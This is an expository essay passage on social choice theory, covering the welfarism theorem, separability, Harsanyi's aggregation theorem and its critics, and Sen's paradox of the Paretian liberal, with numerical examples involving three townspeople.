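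Rough comparisons of welfare are often enough to rank social states. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact common scale. Suppose that in the town, a unit of welfare is worth the same for Rosa and Sunil, but a unit of Tess's is worth *k* of theirs. In moving from A to B, Rosa and Sunil together gain 4 + 1 = 5 and Tess loses 4*k*, so total welfare rises if *k* is below 1.25. A utilitarian who knows only that *k* lies between 0.5 and 1.2 can still prefer B. If *k* might be as high as 1.5, the utilitarian can't tell which state has the higher total.

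How hard it is to compare people's welfare also depends on what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons are harder to justify if welfare consists of private experiences than if it consists of objective goods, such as resources or the things a person is able to do. Sen favours capabilities, the real opportunities people have to live well, partly because satisfaction is a poor guide when people have learned to want very little. Capabilities are easier to observe than feelings, but two people with the same opportunities may still fare very differently.

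Sen also notes that if the comparisons are value judgements, people will disagree about them, and combining their opinions is another problem of social choice. Since some parents would refuse to say which of their children is worse off, it would be unwise to expect a complete set of comparisons for a whole society. This is a reason to accept gaps in the social ranking, but refusing all comparisons would leave far more.

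### How rights, desert and history drop out

The rules described so far rank states only by their lists of welfare numbers. The welfarism theorem states that any rule must do this if it meets three conditions, none of which mentions rights, desert or history. The conditions are Pareto indifference, independence and unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to produce a complete and transitive ranking however welfare numbers are assigned to states. If two pairs of states have the same two lists, a rule that meets all three conditions must rank both pairs the same way.

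An example with four states shows why. In *x* and *z* the residents live quietly. Rosa has done well in the other two, through honest work in *y* and by defrauding Tess in *w*.

1. On one assignment of numbers, *x* has the list (6, 6, 6) and *y* has (10, 7, 2).
2. On another assignment, *z* has (6, 6, 6) and *w* has (10, 7, 2).
3. Unrestricted domain lets us consider an assignment on which *x* and *z* both have (6, 6, 6), while *y* and *w* both have (10, 7, 2).
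4. By independence, the rule ranks *x* and *y* here as it did in step 1, and *z* and *w* as it did in step 2.
5. By Pareto indifference, *x* ties with *z*, and *y* ties with *w*. By transitivity, the rule must then rank *z* and *w* in the same way as *x* and *y*.
6. The ranking in step 2 must therefore match the ranking in step 1, and the fraud has made no difference.

The argument excludes rights in the same way if the fraud is replaced with opened letters. Pareto indifference excludes them in step 5, and the other conditions extend the result to states whose lists differ under the original assignment. The proof is longer when the two pairs overlap, but it uses the same reasoning.

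The theorem still follows when independence does not itself exclude information other than welfare. In their defence of welfarism, Blackorby and colleagues allow the other facts about each state to vary as well. Their version of independence applies only if both the welfare numbers and all the other facts about the two states are the same, so on its own it lets a rule use those facts. This answers the suspicion that independence assumes the conclusion by admitting only information about welfare.

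They treat desert in a similar way. To leave room for rules that favour people who work hard, they assume only that nothing changes if two people exchange their personal characteristics as well as their welfare. But the other conditions already rule out using such characteristics, so (10, 7, 2) and (2, 7, 10) must tie, even if Rosa works hard and Tess does not.

### Which condition should a critic reject?

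Someone who thinks that C, the state with the opened letters, is worse than A has to reject Pareto indifference, which by itself makes the two tie. Rejecting independence or unrestricted domain instead would leave A and C tied, but it would let rights affect other comparisons. For instance, if the rule had to handle only one assignment of numbers, and no two states had the same list, Pareto indifference would not rule out any ranking.

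Rejecting transitivity doesn't help with A and C either. The theorem needs transitivity, but *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* (Nebel 2024) shows that welfarism does not. Some people would save many people from a moderate impairment rather than one from a severe impairment, and would save even more people from a slight impairment rather than the many from the moderate one. Yet they would save the one person from the severe impairment rather than any number from a slight one. These choices form a cycle, so they can't be based on a ranking, but they may still depend only on how well off each person would be.

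Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference with a principle they call minimal individual goodness, which holds that one state is better than another only if at least one person is better off in it. They argue that without this principle we might recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and may do harm.

Sen's best-known counterexample to welfarism involves two people, one poor and hungry with a welfare of 40, the other rich with 100. Giving some of the rich person's food to the poor person would raise the poor person's welfare to 70 and lower the rich person's to 80. If the poor person is a sadist, letting him torture the rich person could have the same effect on their welfare. A welfarist judges states only by people's welfare, so one who approves of the transfer must also approve of the torture. Blackorby and colleagues reply that the example relies on implausible assumptions,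 namely that torturing someone can do a starving person as much good as food, that being tortured is no worse than losing some food, and that permitting torture has no wider effects.

That is a good reason to distrust our reaction to Sen's example, but a weaker reason to distrust our reaction to the opened letters, because a small invasion of privacy with a small compensating benefit is easy to imagine. The critic can therefore reject Pareto indifference without relying on far-fetched cases, but must accept that one state can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. Consistency alone doesn't settle whether that is possible.

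A critic could instead keep the theorem and change what the numbers measure. Nebel points out that the entries in each list could also reflect which of a person's rights others have respected, or how deserving the person is. A and C would then have different lists, and the theorem would no longer imply that they tie. But the lists would measure more than how well people's lives go for them, so the view would be welfarist only in its mathematical form.

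### People a choice does not affect

Welfarism leaves open whether people unaffected by a choice can influence how the options rank. Separability rules this out by requiring that the ranking of two states not depend on the welfare level of anyone who is equally well off in both.

A rank-weighted rule breaks this condition. It orders people from worst off to best off, multiplies each person's welfare by a fixed weight for their rank, and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. The town must choose between giving Rosa and Sunil 8 each, or giving Rosa 4 and Sunil 15.

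| Tess's welfare in both states | Score with (8, 8) | Score with (4, 15) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×0 + 2×8 + 1×8 = 24 | 3×0 + 2×4 + 1×15 = 23 | (8, 8) |
| 20 | 3×8 + 2×8 + 1×20 = 60 | 3×4 + 2×15 + 1×20 = 62 | (4, 15) |

The choice doesn't affect Tess, but her welfare determines which positions Rosa and Sunil occupy. When Tess has 0, Rosa's welfare counts twice as much as Sunil's in (4, 15). When Tess has 20, Rosa's counts one and a half times as much. A prioritarian gives Rosa's 4 the same weight in both cases, because the weight depends on how well off Rosa is, not on how many people are worse off than she is.

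Separability has practical appeal because, without it, a town deciding on pensions today might have to investigate how its medieval residents fared. Blackorby and colleagues point out that separability also allows a consistent ranking for each subgroup, such as a generation, whatever happens to everyone else. But some people care about the pattern of welfare across a whole society, which includes people the decision doesn't affect. If everyone else in the town has a welfare level of 20, leaving one resident at 4 may seem worse than it would in a town where many are at 4.

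Combined with a few other conditions, separability almost determines the form of the rule. Blackorby and colleagues prove that if there are at least three people, a welfarist rule is separable, anonymous and continuous and satisfies strong Pareto exactly when it compares states by the total

*g*(*w₁*) + *g*(*w₂*) + … + *g*(*wₙ*),

where *wᵢ* is person *i*'s welfare and *g* is a continuous, increasing function, the same for everyone. Tess's level must not affect how the rule weighs Rosa against Sunil, Rosa's must not affect how it weighs Sunil against Tess, and so on for every group. These overlapping demands can be met only by scoring each person separately and adding the scores. If *g* is a straight line, the rule is utilitarian, and if *g* is concave, it is prioritarian.

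Continuity means that tiny changes in welfare don't cause jumps in the ranking. Leximin is separable but not continuous. It ranks (6, 100, 100) above (6, 6, 6), but ranks (5.999, 100, 100) below (6, 6, 6). Maximin is continuous but not separable. If Tess has 0 whatever happens, maximin ranks (8, 8) and (4, 15) for the other two people as equally good, but if she has 20 whatever happens, it ranks (8, 8) higher.

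Rules that rank social states can therefore be sorted into four classes:

| Class | Examples | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of welfare | Utilitarianism | B better | Tie |
| Separable, but not simple sums | Sum of square roots, product, leximin | A better | Tie |
| Welfarist, but not separable | Maximin, weights of 3, 2 and 1 | A better | Tie |
| Not welfarist | Total welfare minus 1 for each resident whose letters someone secretly opens | B better | A better |

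The last two classes are easy to confuse because people in both may say they care about more than how each person fares. Someone who objects to the gap between Rosa's 10 and Tess's 2 can still be a welfarist, because the gap, unlike the opening of the letters, can be worked out from the welfare numbers.

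## Does rational choice under risk force society to add up welfare?

Separability and its companion conditions leave a choice between adding up welfare and adding up some curved function of it. In two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued that risk settles the choice. A government that builds a dam or licenses a drug rarely knows which social state will follow, so it has to rank gambles over states. Harsanyi argued that anyone who ranks such gambles rationally, and who respects what is better for each person, must add up welfare itself. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, the papers did not obviously belong to welfare economics or to social choice theory, and economists took time to see that they had taken both fields in a new direction.

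### From gambles to a weighted sum

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and ranks prospects by their totals. A person's utilities come from her own ranking of prospects, as the children's did in Peitler and Schlag's example. The zero and unit of her utility scale are arbitrary.

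The theory rests on four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are familiar. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. The fourth axiom, independence, differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. It requires that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.

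Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms.
2. The social ranking of prospects obeys them too.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society.

The third premise is Pareto indifference applied to prospects, and economists call principles of this kind "ex ante", since they apply before anyone knows the outcome. Harsanyi meant it to keep out any separate interests of the state or of impersonal cultural values. From these premises he derived that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

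U(*x*) = *a₁u₁*(*x*) + *a₂u₂*(*x*) + … + *aₙuₙ*(*x*) + *b*.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Take just Rosa and Tess. By the third premise, two prospects tie if they give Rosa the same expected utility and also give Tess the same expected utility. Social utility therefore depends only on that pair of numbers, so write it as *F*(*r*, *t*) and set *F*(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two tosses of a fair coin:

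- Heads gives (*r*, *t*), and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (*r*, 0), and tails gives (0, *t*).

Rosa expects *r*/2 from either toss and Tess expects *t*/2, so the two tosses rank equally. By the second premise, the first toss has a social utility of half *F*(*r*, *t*), and the second has half *F*(*r*, 0) plus half *F*(0, *t*). Therefore *F*(*r*, *t*) = *F*(*r*, 0) + *F*(0, *t*). Each part is also a straight line. If *r* lies between 0 and 1, the outcome (*r*, 0) is as good for both people as a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability *r* and (0, 0) otherwise, so *F*(*r*, 0) is *r* times *F*(1, 0). Rosa's weight is *F*(1, 0) and Tess's is *F*(0, 1). The same steps work for larger groups.

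The proof assumes that people's outcomes can be combined freely, so that an outcome such as (*r*, 0) always exists. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless, because ethical theory may consider cases that are merely possible, and mathematicians have proved the theorem without it.

### How much does each person count?

Harsanyi's premises guarantee that weights exist but barely restrict their size. With Pareto indifference alone, a weight can be negative, so that society counts a person's good against a state. Pivato sets out two stronger Pareto conditions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If society must rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must also rank the first strictly higher whenever at least one of them strictly prefers it, every weight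 is positive. But a judge who gave Rosa's utility a thousand times the weight of Tess's would still satisfy all of these conditions.

Setting all the weights to 1 does not show that people count equally, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, and changing the unit can turn any positive weight into 1. Peitler and Schlag choose the units by putting everyone on a 0-to-1 scale. Another way is to assume that people's welfare levels are comparable and that it makes no difference who has which level. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the same utility function of welfare then applies to everyone, so the weights are equal. It also follows that everyone should have the same attitude to risks with welfare, which they admit is hard to believe.

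Sen also objected that the weights might change whenever somebody's preferences do, because Harsanyi took one set of individual utilities as given. Tess might lose influence by coming to like parks. Mongin (1994) responded in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* with a version of the theorem that covers all possible assignments of utilities at once. He added a condition like Arrow's independence and proved that the same weights must then apply to every assignment. A symmetry requirement makes these weights equal. This answers Sen's objection, but equal weights are meaningful only if a unit of one person's utility is comparable with a unit of another's, which the theorem cannot establish.

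Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, assumes from the start that everyone counts equally. An impartial observer ranks states as if she had an equal chance of being each member of the society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If she obeys expected utility theory, she ranks states by the average of everyone's utility. Rawls used a similar device but reached maximin because he gave his choosers a different decision rule. For Harsanyi's observer, state B is a gamble with an average welfare of about 6.33, while A gives her 6 for certain. Whether she should take the gamble depends on how much risk it is right to take with one's welfare, which the argument leaves open.

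### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi proved his theorem for "utility" as a number that represents preferences, and then claimed to have justified utilitarianism, which concerns "utility" as welfare. *Lessons from economics* identifies this double meaning as a source of mistakes.

Sen objected to this step, and the economist John Weymark later stated the objection formally. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare, and compare the welfare levels (5, 5) with (16, 0).

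| | (5, 5) | (16, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 | 16 |
| Sum of utilities | √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 | √16 + √0 = 4 |

Harsanyi's sum favours (5, 5), though total welfare is much higher in (16, 0). The example satisfies his premises. Someone with this utility function is better off with 5 for certain than with an even chance of 16 or 0, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √16 is 2. That is cautious but consistent. A sum of square roots of welfare is a prioritarian rule, so the theorem alone can't show that utilitarians are right and prioritarians wrong.

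The theorem does rule out one combination of views. Suppose a prioritarian judges outcomes for society by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, but holds that the best prospect for each person is the one with the highest expected welfare. She must choose between giving two people 5 each for certain and tossing a single coin that gives both of them 16 or both of them 0. The toss is better for each person, with an expected welfare of 8. But its expected sum of square roots is 4, against 4.47 for the certain 5s, so she must choose the prospect that is worse for everyone. She can avoid this by holding that individuals, too, should be cautious with their welfare. Or she can apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and not to prospects, as some prioritarians do. The theorem thus links the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life.

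The philosopher John Broome tried to complete Harsanyi's argument with a principle he called Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. Utility is then a linear function of welfare, so adding up utility amounts to adding up welfare. Broome thinks the hypothesis implausible at first sight, because it makes an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it as good as keeping the welfare one has. But he also doubts that people have a clear idea of how much better one life is than another until someone says how to measure it. If they don't, the hypothesis can define the measure.

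In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) credited Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse with noticing a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it gave a compelling moral reason to measure welfare that way.

Hilary Greaves took the idea about measurement further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She points out that calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suggests that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before the 1940s, was unsettled in the same way. People could say which life was better but had not fixed what counted as twice as large an improvement. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to settle the meaning by using expected utility,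 much as physicists settled what "mass" would mean after relativity.

Greaves's defence assumes that "well-being" does not already name a definite quantity with a different scale, and she holds this assumption only tentatively. If it is false, she accepts that Harsanyi's premises would refute utilitarianism. Some health economists fix a scale by asking how many years in a given state are worth one year in good health, but this assumes that welfare adds up over time. A more general method is to ask people to rank changes, for instance whether moving from a poor life to a middling one is a bigger improvement than moving from a middling life to a good one. Anyone who trusts such judgements has a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on choices between gambles, and for them the square-root example is still a good objection. Greaves clears Harsanyi of a confusion, but her reading makes utilitarianism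 easier to defend partly by making it claim less. On that reading, someone who ranks (5, 5) above (16, 0) need not disagree with a utilitarian, because the two may only be using different scales.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, avoid the question of definition. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, measured without reference to risk. They then assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities, so her ranking of riskless outcomes follows both this sum and the sum of welfare. If the outcomes are varied enough, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of her welfare. Any other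 observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions, whatever her moral views, must therefore rank states by a weighted sum of welfare.

In the square-root example the two sums disagree about (5, 5) and (16, 0), so the utilitarian's ranking has no extension of the required kind. Fleurbaey and Mongin assume that the extension is possible because, they say, no utilitarian would deny it. But Sen was not defending utilitarianism. He could reject their assumption and conclude that, if caution with one's welfare is right, classical utilitarianism conflicts with the Pareto principle under risk. Their result does show that the theorem bears on utilitarianism, which Sen had denied. They do not claim to have shown that utilitarianism is true, and the weights in their sum may still be unequal.

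### Which premises matter most?

Real judges may satisfy Harsanyi's conditions only roughly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) shows that small breaches of the Pareto principle produce only small departures from adding up utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds *x* at least as good as *y*, society's utility for *x* falls short of its utility for *y* by at most ε. Then society's utility is never more than ε/2 away from some weighted sum of individual utilities.

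A good test is the rule that takes total welfare and subtracts 1 for each resident whose letters someone secretly opens. Assume for now that utility equals welfare. The rule scores A at 18 and D at 18.3 − 1 = 17.3, so it ranks A higher although everyone is better off in D. With three residents, the penalty lies between 0 and 3, so ε is 3, and the rule always stays within 1.5 of a plain sum (total welfare minus 1.5). The rule is nearly utilitarian in that sense, but the small difference reflects the judge's entire concern for privacy. The bound does not settle the moral question of whether that difference is negligible. Nascimento also relaxes only the Pareto condition, so individuals and society must still obey expected utility theory exactly.

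The argument for adding up welfare largely holds even without completeness. Suppose Tess is unsure whether moving from A to B would cost her 4 units of utility or 6. We can represent her by a set of utility functions, and say that she prefers one prospect to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. In 2015 Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed that, under the usual Pareto principle, each utility function society uses must be a weighted sum of functions drawn from the individuals' sets. But society need not use every such combination. It could use only the figure of 4 for Tess's loss, and rank B above A because Rosa gains 4 and Sunil gains 1.

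Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, block this with a second principle. If nobody finds one prospect at least as good as another, society must not find it so either. They prove that, if everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way without hesitation, every combination of individual utility functions must then appear in some weighted sum that society uses. With equal weights in each sum, the move to B scores +1 on one of Tess's functions and −1 on the other, so society must withhold judgement as well. Society still adds up welfare, but individuals' doubts can leave its ranking incomplete.

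Continuity can be dropped too. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) let people regard some goods as infinitely more valuable than others, and drop the assumption that the population is finite. They keep little of the expected utility axioms beyond a strong form of independence, and the social ranking still depends linearly on the individual rankings. A critic of Harsanyi therefore gains little by arguing that some comparisons are hard or that some goods have absolute priority, and does better to attack independence or the Pareto principle for prospects.

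### Diamond's coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Peter Diamond objected to requiring social rankings to satisfy independence. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, such as a place in a clinic, and two people who need it equally and would benefit equally. It can give the place to Rosa outright or toss a fair coin between Rosa and Tess. If it makes no difference which of them gets the place, both outcomes have the same social utility, say 1. The toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so on Harsanyi's account it is no better than giving Rosa the place outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Tess a fair chance.

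His view is consistent with the Pareto principle, since Rosa would rather have the place outright than toss a coin for it, but it breaches independence. If giving the place to Rosa is exactly as good as giving it to Tess, independence requires the two options to remain equally good when each is mixed with an even chance of giving it to Tess. The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second is simply giving the place to Tess.

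One could build Diamond's intuition into a rule by applying a curved function to each person's chance and adding the results. With square roots, giving Rosa the place outright scores √1 + √0 = 1, and the toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41. But if Rosa wins the toss, her chance is now 1 and Tess's is 0, so another toss would again score higher. Most people think a single fair toss settles the matter, and to agree with them, the judge has to remember that the toss took place.

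A defender of Harsanyi could therefore include the fairness in the description of the outcome. "Rosa gets the place after a fair toss" and "Rosa gets the place because an official picked her" then become different social states. If the first has a utility of 1.2 and the second 1, the toss is better and the expected utility axioms still hold. The definition of a social state used here allows this because it includes how the state came about.

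But if Rosa and Tess are each exactly as well off in the two states, Pareto indifference still makes the states equally good, and the toss adds nothing. The judge must therefore either say that unfair treatment makes Tess's life go worse, even if she never learns how the official chose, or give up Pareto indifference and Harsanyi's theorem with it. Finer descriptions also make the axioms less informative, because almost any apparent violation disappears if the judge may split one outcome into two. The judge therefore needs a separate account of which differences count. Finally, expected utility theory requires a ranking of every prospect, including the certainty that Rosa gets the place after a fair toss, which is close to a contradiction.

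Broome gives some support to treating fairness as a good that can be weighed against others. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998) he considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. A judge who agrees can keep expected utility theory, but she is no longer adding up only welfare unless fair treatment is part of how well a person's life goes.

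### Agreeing for different reasons

The Pareto principle for prospects can also be disputed, and Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject it. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people a welfare of 10 and the other nothing, while the alternative is 4.9 each for certain. If each person cares only about expected welfare, the toss is better for both, because it gives each an expected 5. But an egalitarian who thinks (4.9, 4.9) better than either (10, 0) or (0, 10) knows that she will wish they had taken the certain option however the coin lands. The toss is certain to produce inequality, but this can't be seen by looking at each person's prospect separately. The same worry applies to the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, which has to treat a toss that leaves two people equal however it lands as exactly as good as a toss that always benefits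 just one of them.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. When people disagree about the facts, the premises conflict. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, and Mongin proved another in 1995. For example, suppose Rosa thinks a new road has an 80 per cent chance of bringing visitors to the town, and Sunil thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Let *p* be the probability that society assigns.

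- One bet affects only Rosa. She gains 1 unit of utility if visitors come and loses 4 if they don't. She expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so she is indifferent to the bet, and so is everybody else. Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent too. If Rosa has any weight at all, *p* must be 0.8.
- Another bet affects only Sunil. He gains 4 if visitors come and loses 1 if they don't. He expects 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. If Sunil has any weight, *p* must be 0.2.

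If two people assign different probabilities, society can't adopt both, so it must give one person's preferences no weight. With more people, only those who share society's probabilities can have weight, and if no two people have the same probabilities, at most one person can.

We may not have to give up addition, because such agreement may not deserve respect. Suppose Rosa and Sunil bet one unit of utility against each other on whether visitors will come. Each expects to gain 0.6, so both favour the bet, although whatever one wins the other loses. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that individuals are sovereign in matters of taste, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler accordingly limited the Pareto principle to comparisons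 in which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The conflict then disappears, and society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, while its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

Letting people be vague about probabilities helps less than one might hope. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who each consider a set of probabilities and withhold judgement when these rank the options differently. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, society's set must lie within the overlap of the sets held by everyone who has positive weight. The paper also shows that a stronger demand to respect everyone's tastes and beliefs forces society to ignore some people's tastes, even if everyone holds the same set.

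These impossibilities arise from combining preferences that already reflect people's own forecasts. A judge who wants to know what would be good for Rosa and Sunil can instead apply her own best estimate of the odds to both. This avoids the conflict over *p*, but she may rank one prospect below another even though every resident prefers the first.

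## Can a society respect both unanimous preferences and individual rights?

Rosa and Sunil both wanted to bet on the town's visitors only because at least one of them was wrong about the odds. But unanimous preferences can conflict with rights even when nobody is mistaken. Sen discovered this while examining a common complaint against majority rule. He wrote in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that if you would rather have pink walls than white, society should let you have them, even if most people would like yours to be white. He found that even a very weak form of this idea conflicts with the Pareto principle.

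### Sen's theorem

Sen kept two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle, and added a third, minimal liberty, which requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of states. A person is decisive over a pair if society ranks whichever state she prefers above the other, whatever anyone else wants.

The two states in a protected pair are meant to differ only in something private, such as the colour of that person's walls. No rule meets all three conditions. The theorem doesn't use Arrow's independence condition or require the social ranking to be transitive. Tarrant (2004) explains in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty* that Sen required only that the ranking contain no cycles.

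His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, and Lewd thinks reading it would do Prude good. Suppose each has the right to decide between reading the book and leaving it unread.

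- By Prude's right, "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
- By Lewd's right, "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
- By the Pareto principle, "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads", because both prefer it.

The result is a cycle, so whichever state society chooses, another ranks above it. The Pareto principle rules out only "Lewd reads", and the two rights rule out the other two states. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), says the principle requires that Prude read the book because this is Lewd and Prude's "joint first preference". This overstates what the principle requires, since Prude's first preference is for no one to read the book.

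To prove the theorem in general, suppose Rosa is decisive over *x* and *y*, and Sunil over two other states, *z* and *w*. Let Rosa and everyone except Sunil rank the states *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and let Sunil rank them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Society must rank *x* above *y* by Rosa's right, *y* above *z* by unanimity, *z* above *w* by Sunil's right, and *w* above *x* by unanimity, so its ranking forms a cycle. If the two pairs have one state in common, the rankings in the book example produce a cycle. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

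Some critics replied that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box". He argued that it would protect an action only if nobody objected, so it would add nothing to the Pareto principle and would not address privacy or minority rights. Sen's answer is convincing, since people need a right most when others object. The dispute continued, though. According to Erasmo, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, critics in the 1970s and again in the 1990s concluded that Sen's own liberalism was rather illiberal.

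### Rights that conflict with each other

In 1974 Gibbard showed that rights can produce a cycle without any help from the Pareto principle. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, gives a version with shirts. Suppose Rosa and Sunil each own a white shirt and a blue one. Rosa wants to match Sunil, and Sunil wants to look different from Rosa. Each is decisive over any two states that differ only in the colour of his or her own shirt. With Rosa's shirt listed first:

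- Rosa's right puts (white, white) above (blue, white).
- Sunil's right puts (blue, white) above (blue, blue).
- Rosa's right puts (blue, blue) above (white, blue).
- Sunil's right puts (white, blue) above (white, white).

This cycle needs more rights than Sen's. Sen gave each person one protected pair. In the book example, these rights are consistent by themselves, since they rank "Lewd reads" first, "no one reads" second and "Prude reads" third. In general, rights conflict with one another only if the protected pairs form a closed chain that involves more than one person's rights. Giving each person fewer pairs could avoid such chains, but this seems arbitrary. If Rosa may choose her shirt when Sunil wears white, it is hard to see why she may not choose it when he wears blue.

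Gibbard considered protecting only unconditional preferences. Rosa would be decisive in favour of white only if she preferred white whatever Sunil wore, which she doesn't, so the shirts would no longer cause trouble. But the conflict with the Pareto principle then comes back. Suppose Rosa wants white bedroom walls and Sunil wants yellow ones, and each cares even more about the other's walls than about their own. With Rosa's walls first, their rankings are:

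| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | (white, white) | (yellow, white) | (white, yellow) | (yellow, yellow) |
| Sunil | (yellow, yellow) | (yellow, white) | (white, yellow) | (white, white) |

Rosa prefers white for herself whatever Sunil does, and Sunil likewise prefers yellow for himself. If both do as they like, the result is (white, yellow), although both prefer (yellow, white). This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than they could have been. Suzumura proves that the conflict remains even under a weaker Pareto principle, which lets society choose an option that everyone ranks below another as long as it counts the better one as equally eligible.

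Many theorists trace the conflict to the definition of a right as a power over pairs of complete social states. They would instead define rights by the actions open to people or, like the philosopher Robert Nozick, treat them as constraints on social choice. This may solve the shirt problem, because both people can dress as they like whatever happens. It doesn't solve the wall problem, where free choice still leads to a result that both people like less than another. Suzumura and his co-authors Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik believe that the conflict with the Pareto principle persists under virtually every plausible conception of rights.

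### Can people trade their rights?

Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. Gibbard drew on a libertarian tradition in which people are free to use their rights or bargain them away. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell likewise trace Sen's paradox to the assumption that people cannot trade their rights.

Gibbard turned the idea into a rule. A person waives a right if using it would lead to further moves, each backed by someone else's right or by unanimous preference, that leave him with something he likes no better than what he started with. If Prude uses his right to replace "Prude reads" with "no one reads", Lewd can use his own right to move to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes least. Prude therefore waives his right and reads the book. Gibbard proved that rights limited in this way never conflict with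 the Pareto principle or with one another.

In the example of the walls, Gibbard's rule selects (yellow, white), so each person sleeps in a room whose colour they dislike. Suzumura finds this hard to accept. The result would be less strange if Rosa and Sunil had agreed to it, since people often take on something unpleasant in return for something they want more. But the rule doesn't require any agreement. They count as having given up their rights because of their rankings alone, which is a weaker basis for overriding a right than a promise would be.

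The consistency of Gibbard's rule also depends on how it treats people who stand neither to gain nor to lose by using a right, which seems a minor matter morally. In 1976 the economist Jerry Kelly objected that the rule takes away rights that would do their holders no harm. Suppose Rosa cares only about matching Sunil's shirt, and Sunil only about not matching hers. If she changes her shirt to match, he may change his, leaving her with a mismatch no worse than the first. Gibbard's rule suspends her right because she gains nothing by using it. Kelly would suspend it only if she risked ending up worse off, but Suzumura shows that Rosa and Sunil would then keep all their rights and the cycle would return. Kelly also proposed letting people keep a right if they could repair any damage by a further move that others couldn't undo, but this leads to an impossibility too. In Gibbard's defence, Suzumura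 notes that working out all the possible responses takes so much information that it may be unwise to use a right without a positive gain.

Real bargains avoid the problem of presumed consent but can be unstable. Once Rosa and Sunil have agreed on (yellow, white), Rosa would do better to paint her walls white, and Sunil would do better to paint his yellow. Using Nigel Howard's theory of games, Suzumura examines what happens if each can predict how the other will respond. It can then be stable for both to keep the bargain or for both to break it, so the agreement may hold without outside enforcement but isn't guaranteed to. In the version of the shirt example in which the two people care only about whether their shirts match, no outcome is stable for both.

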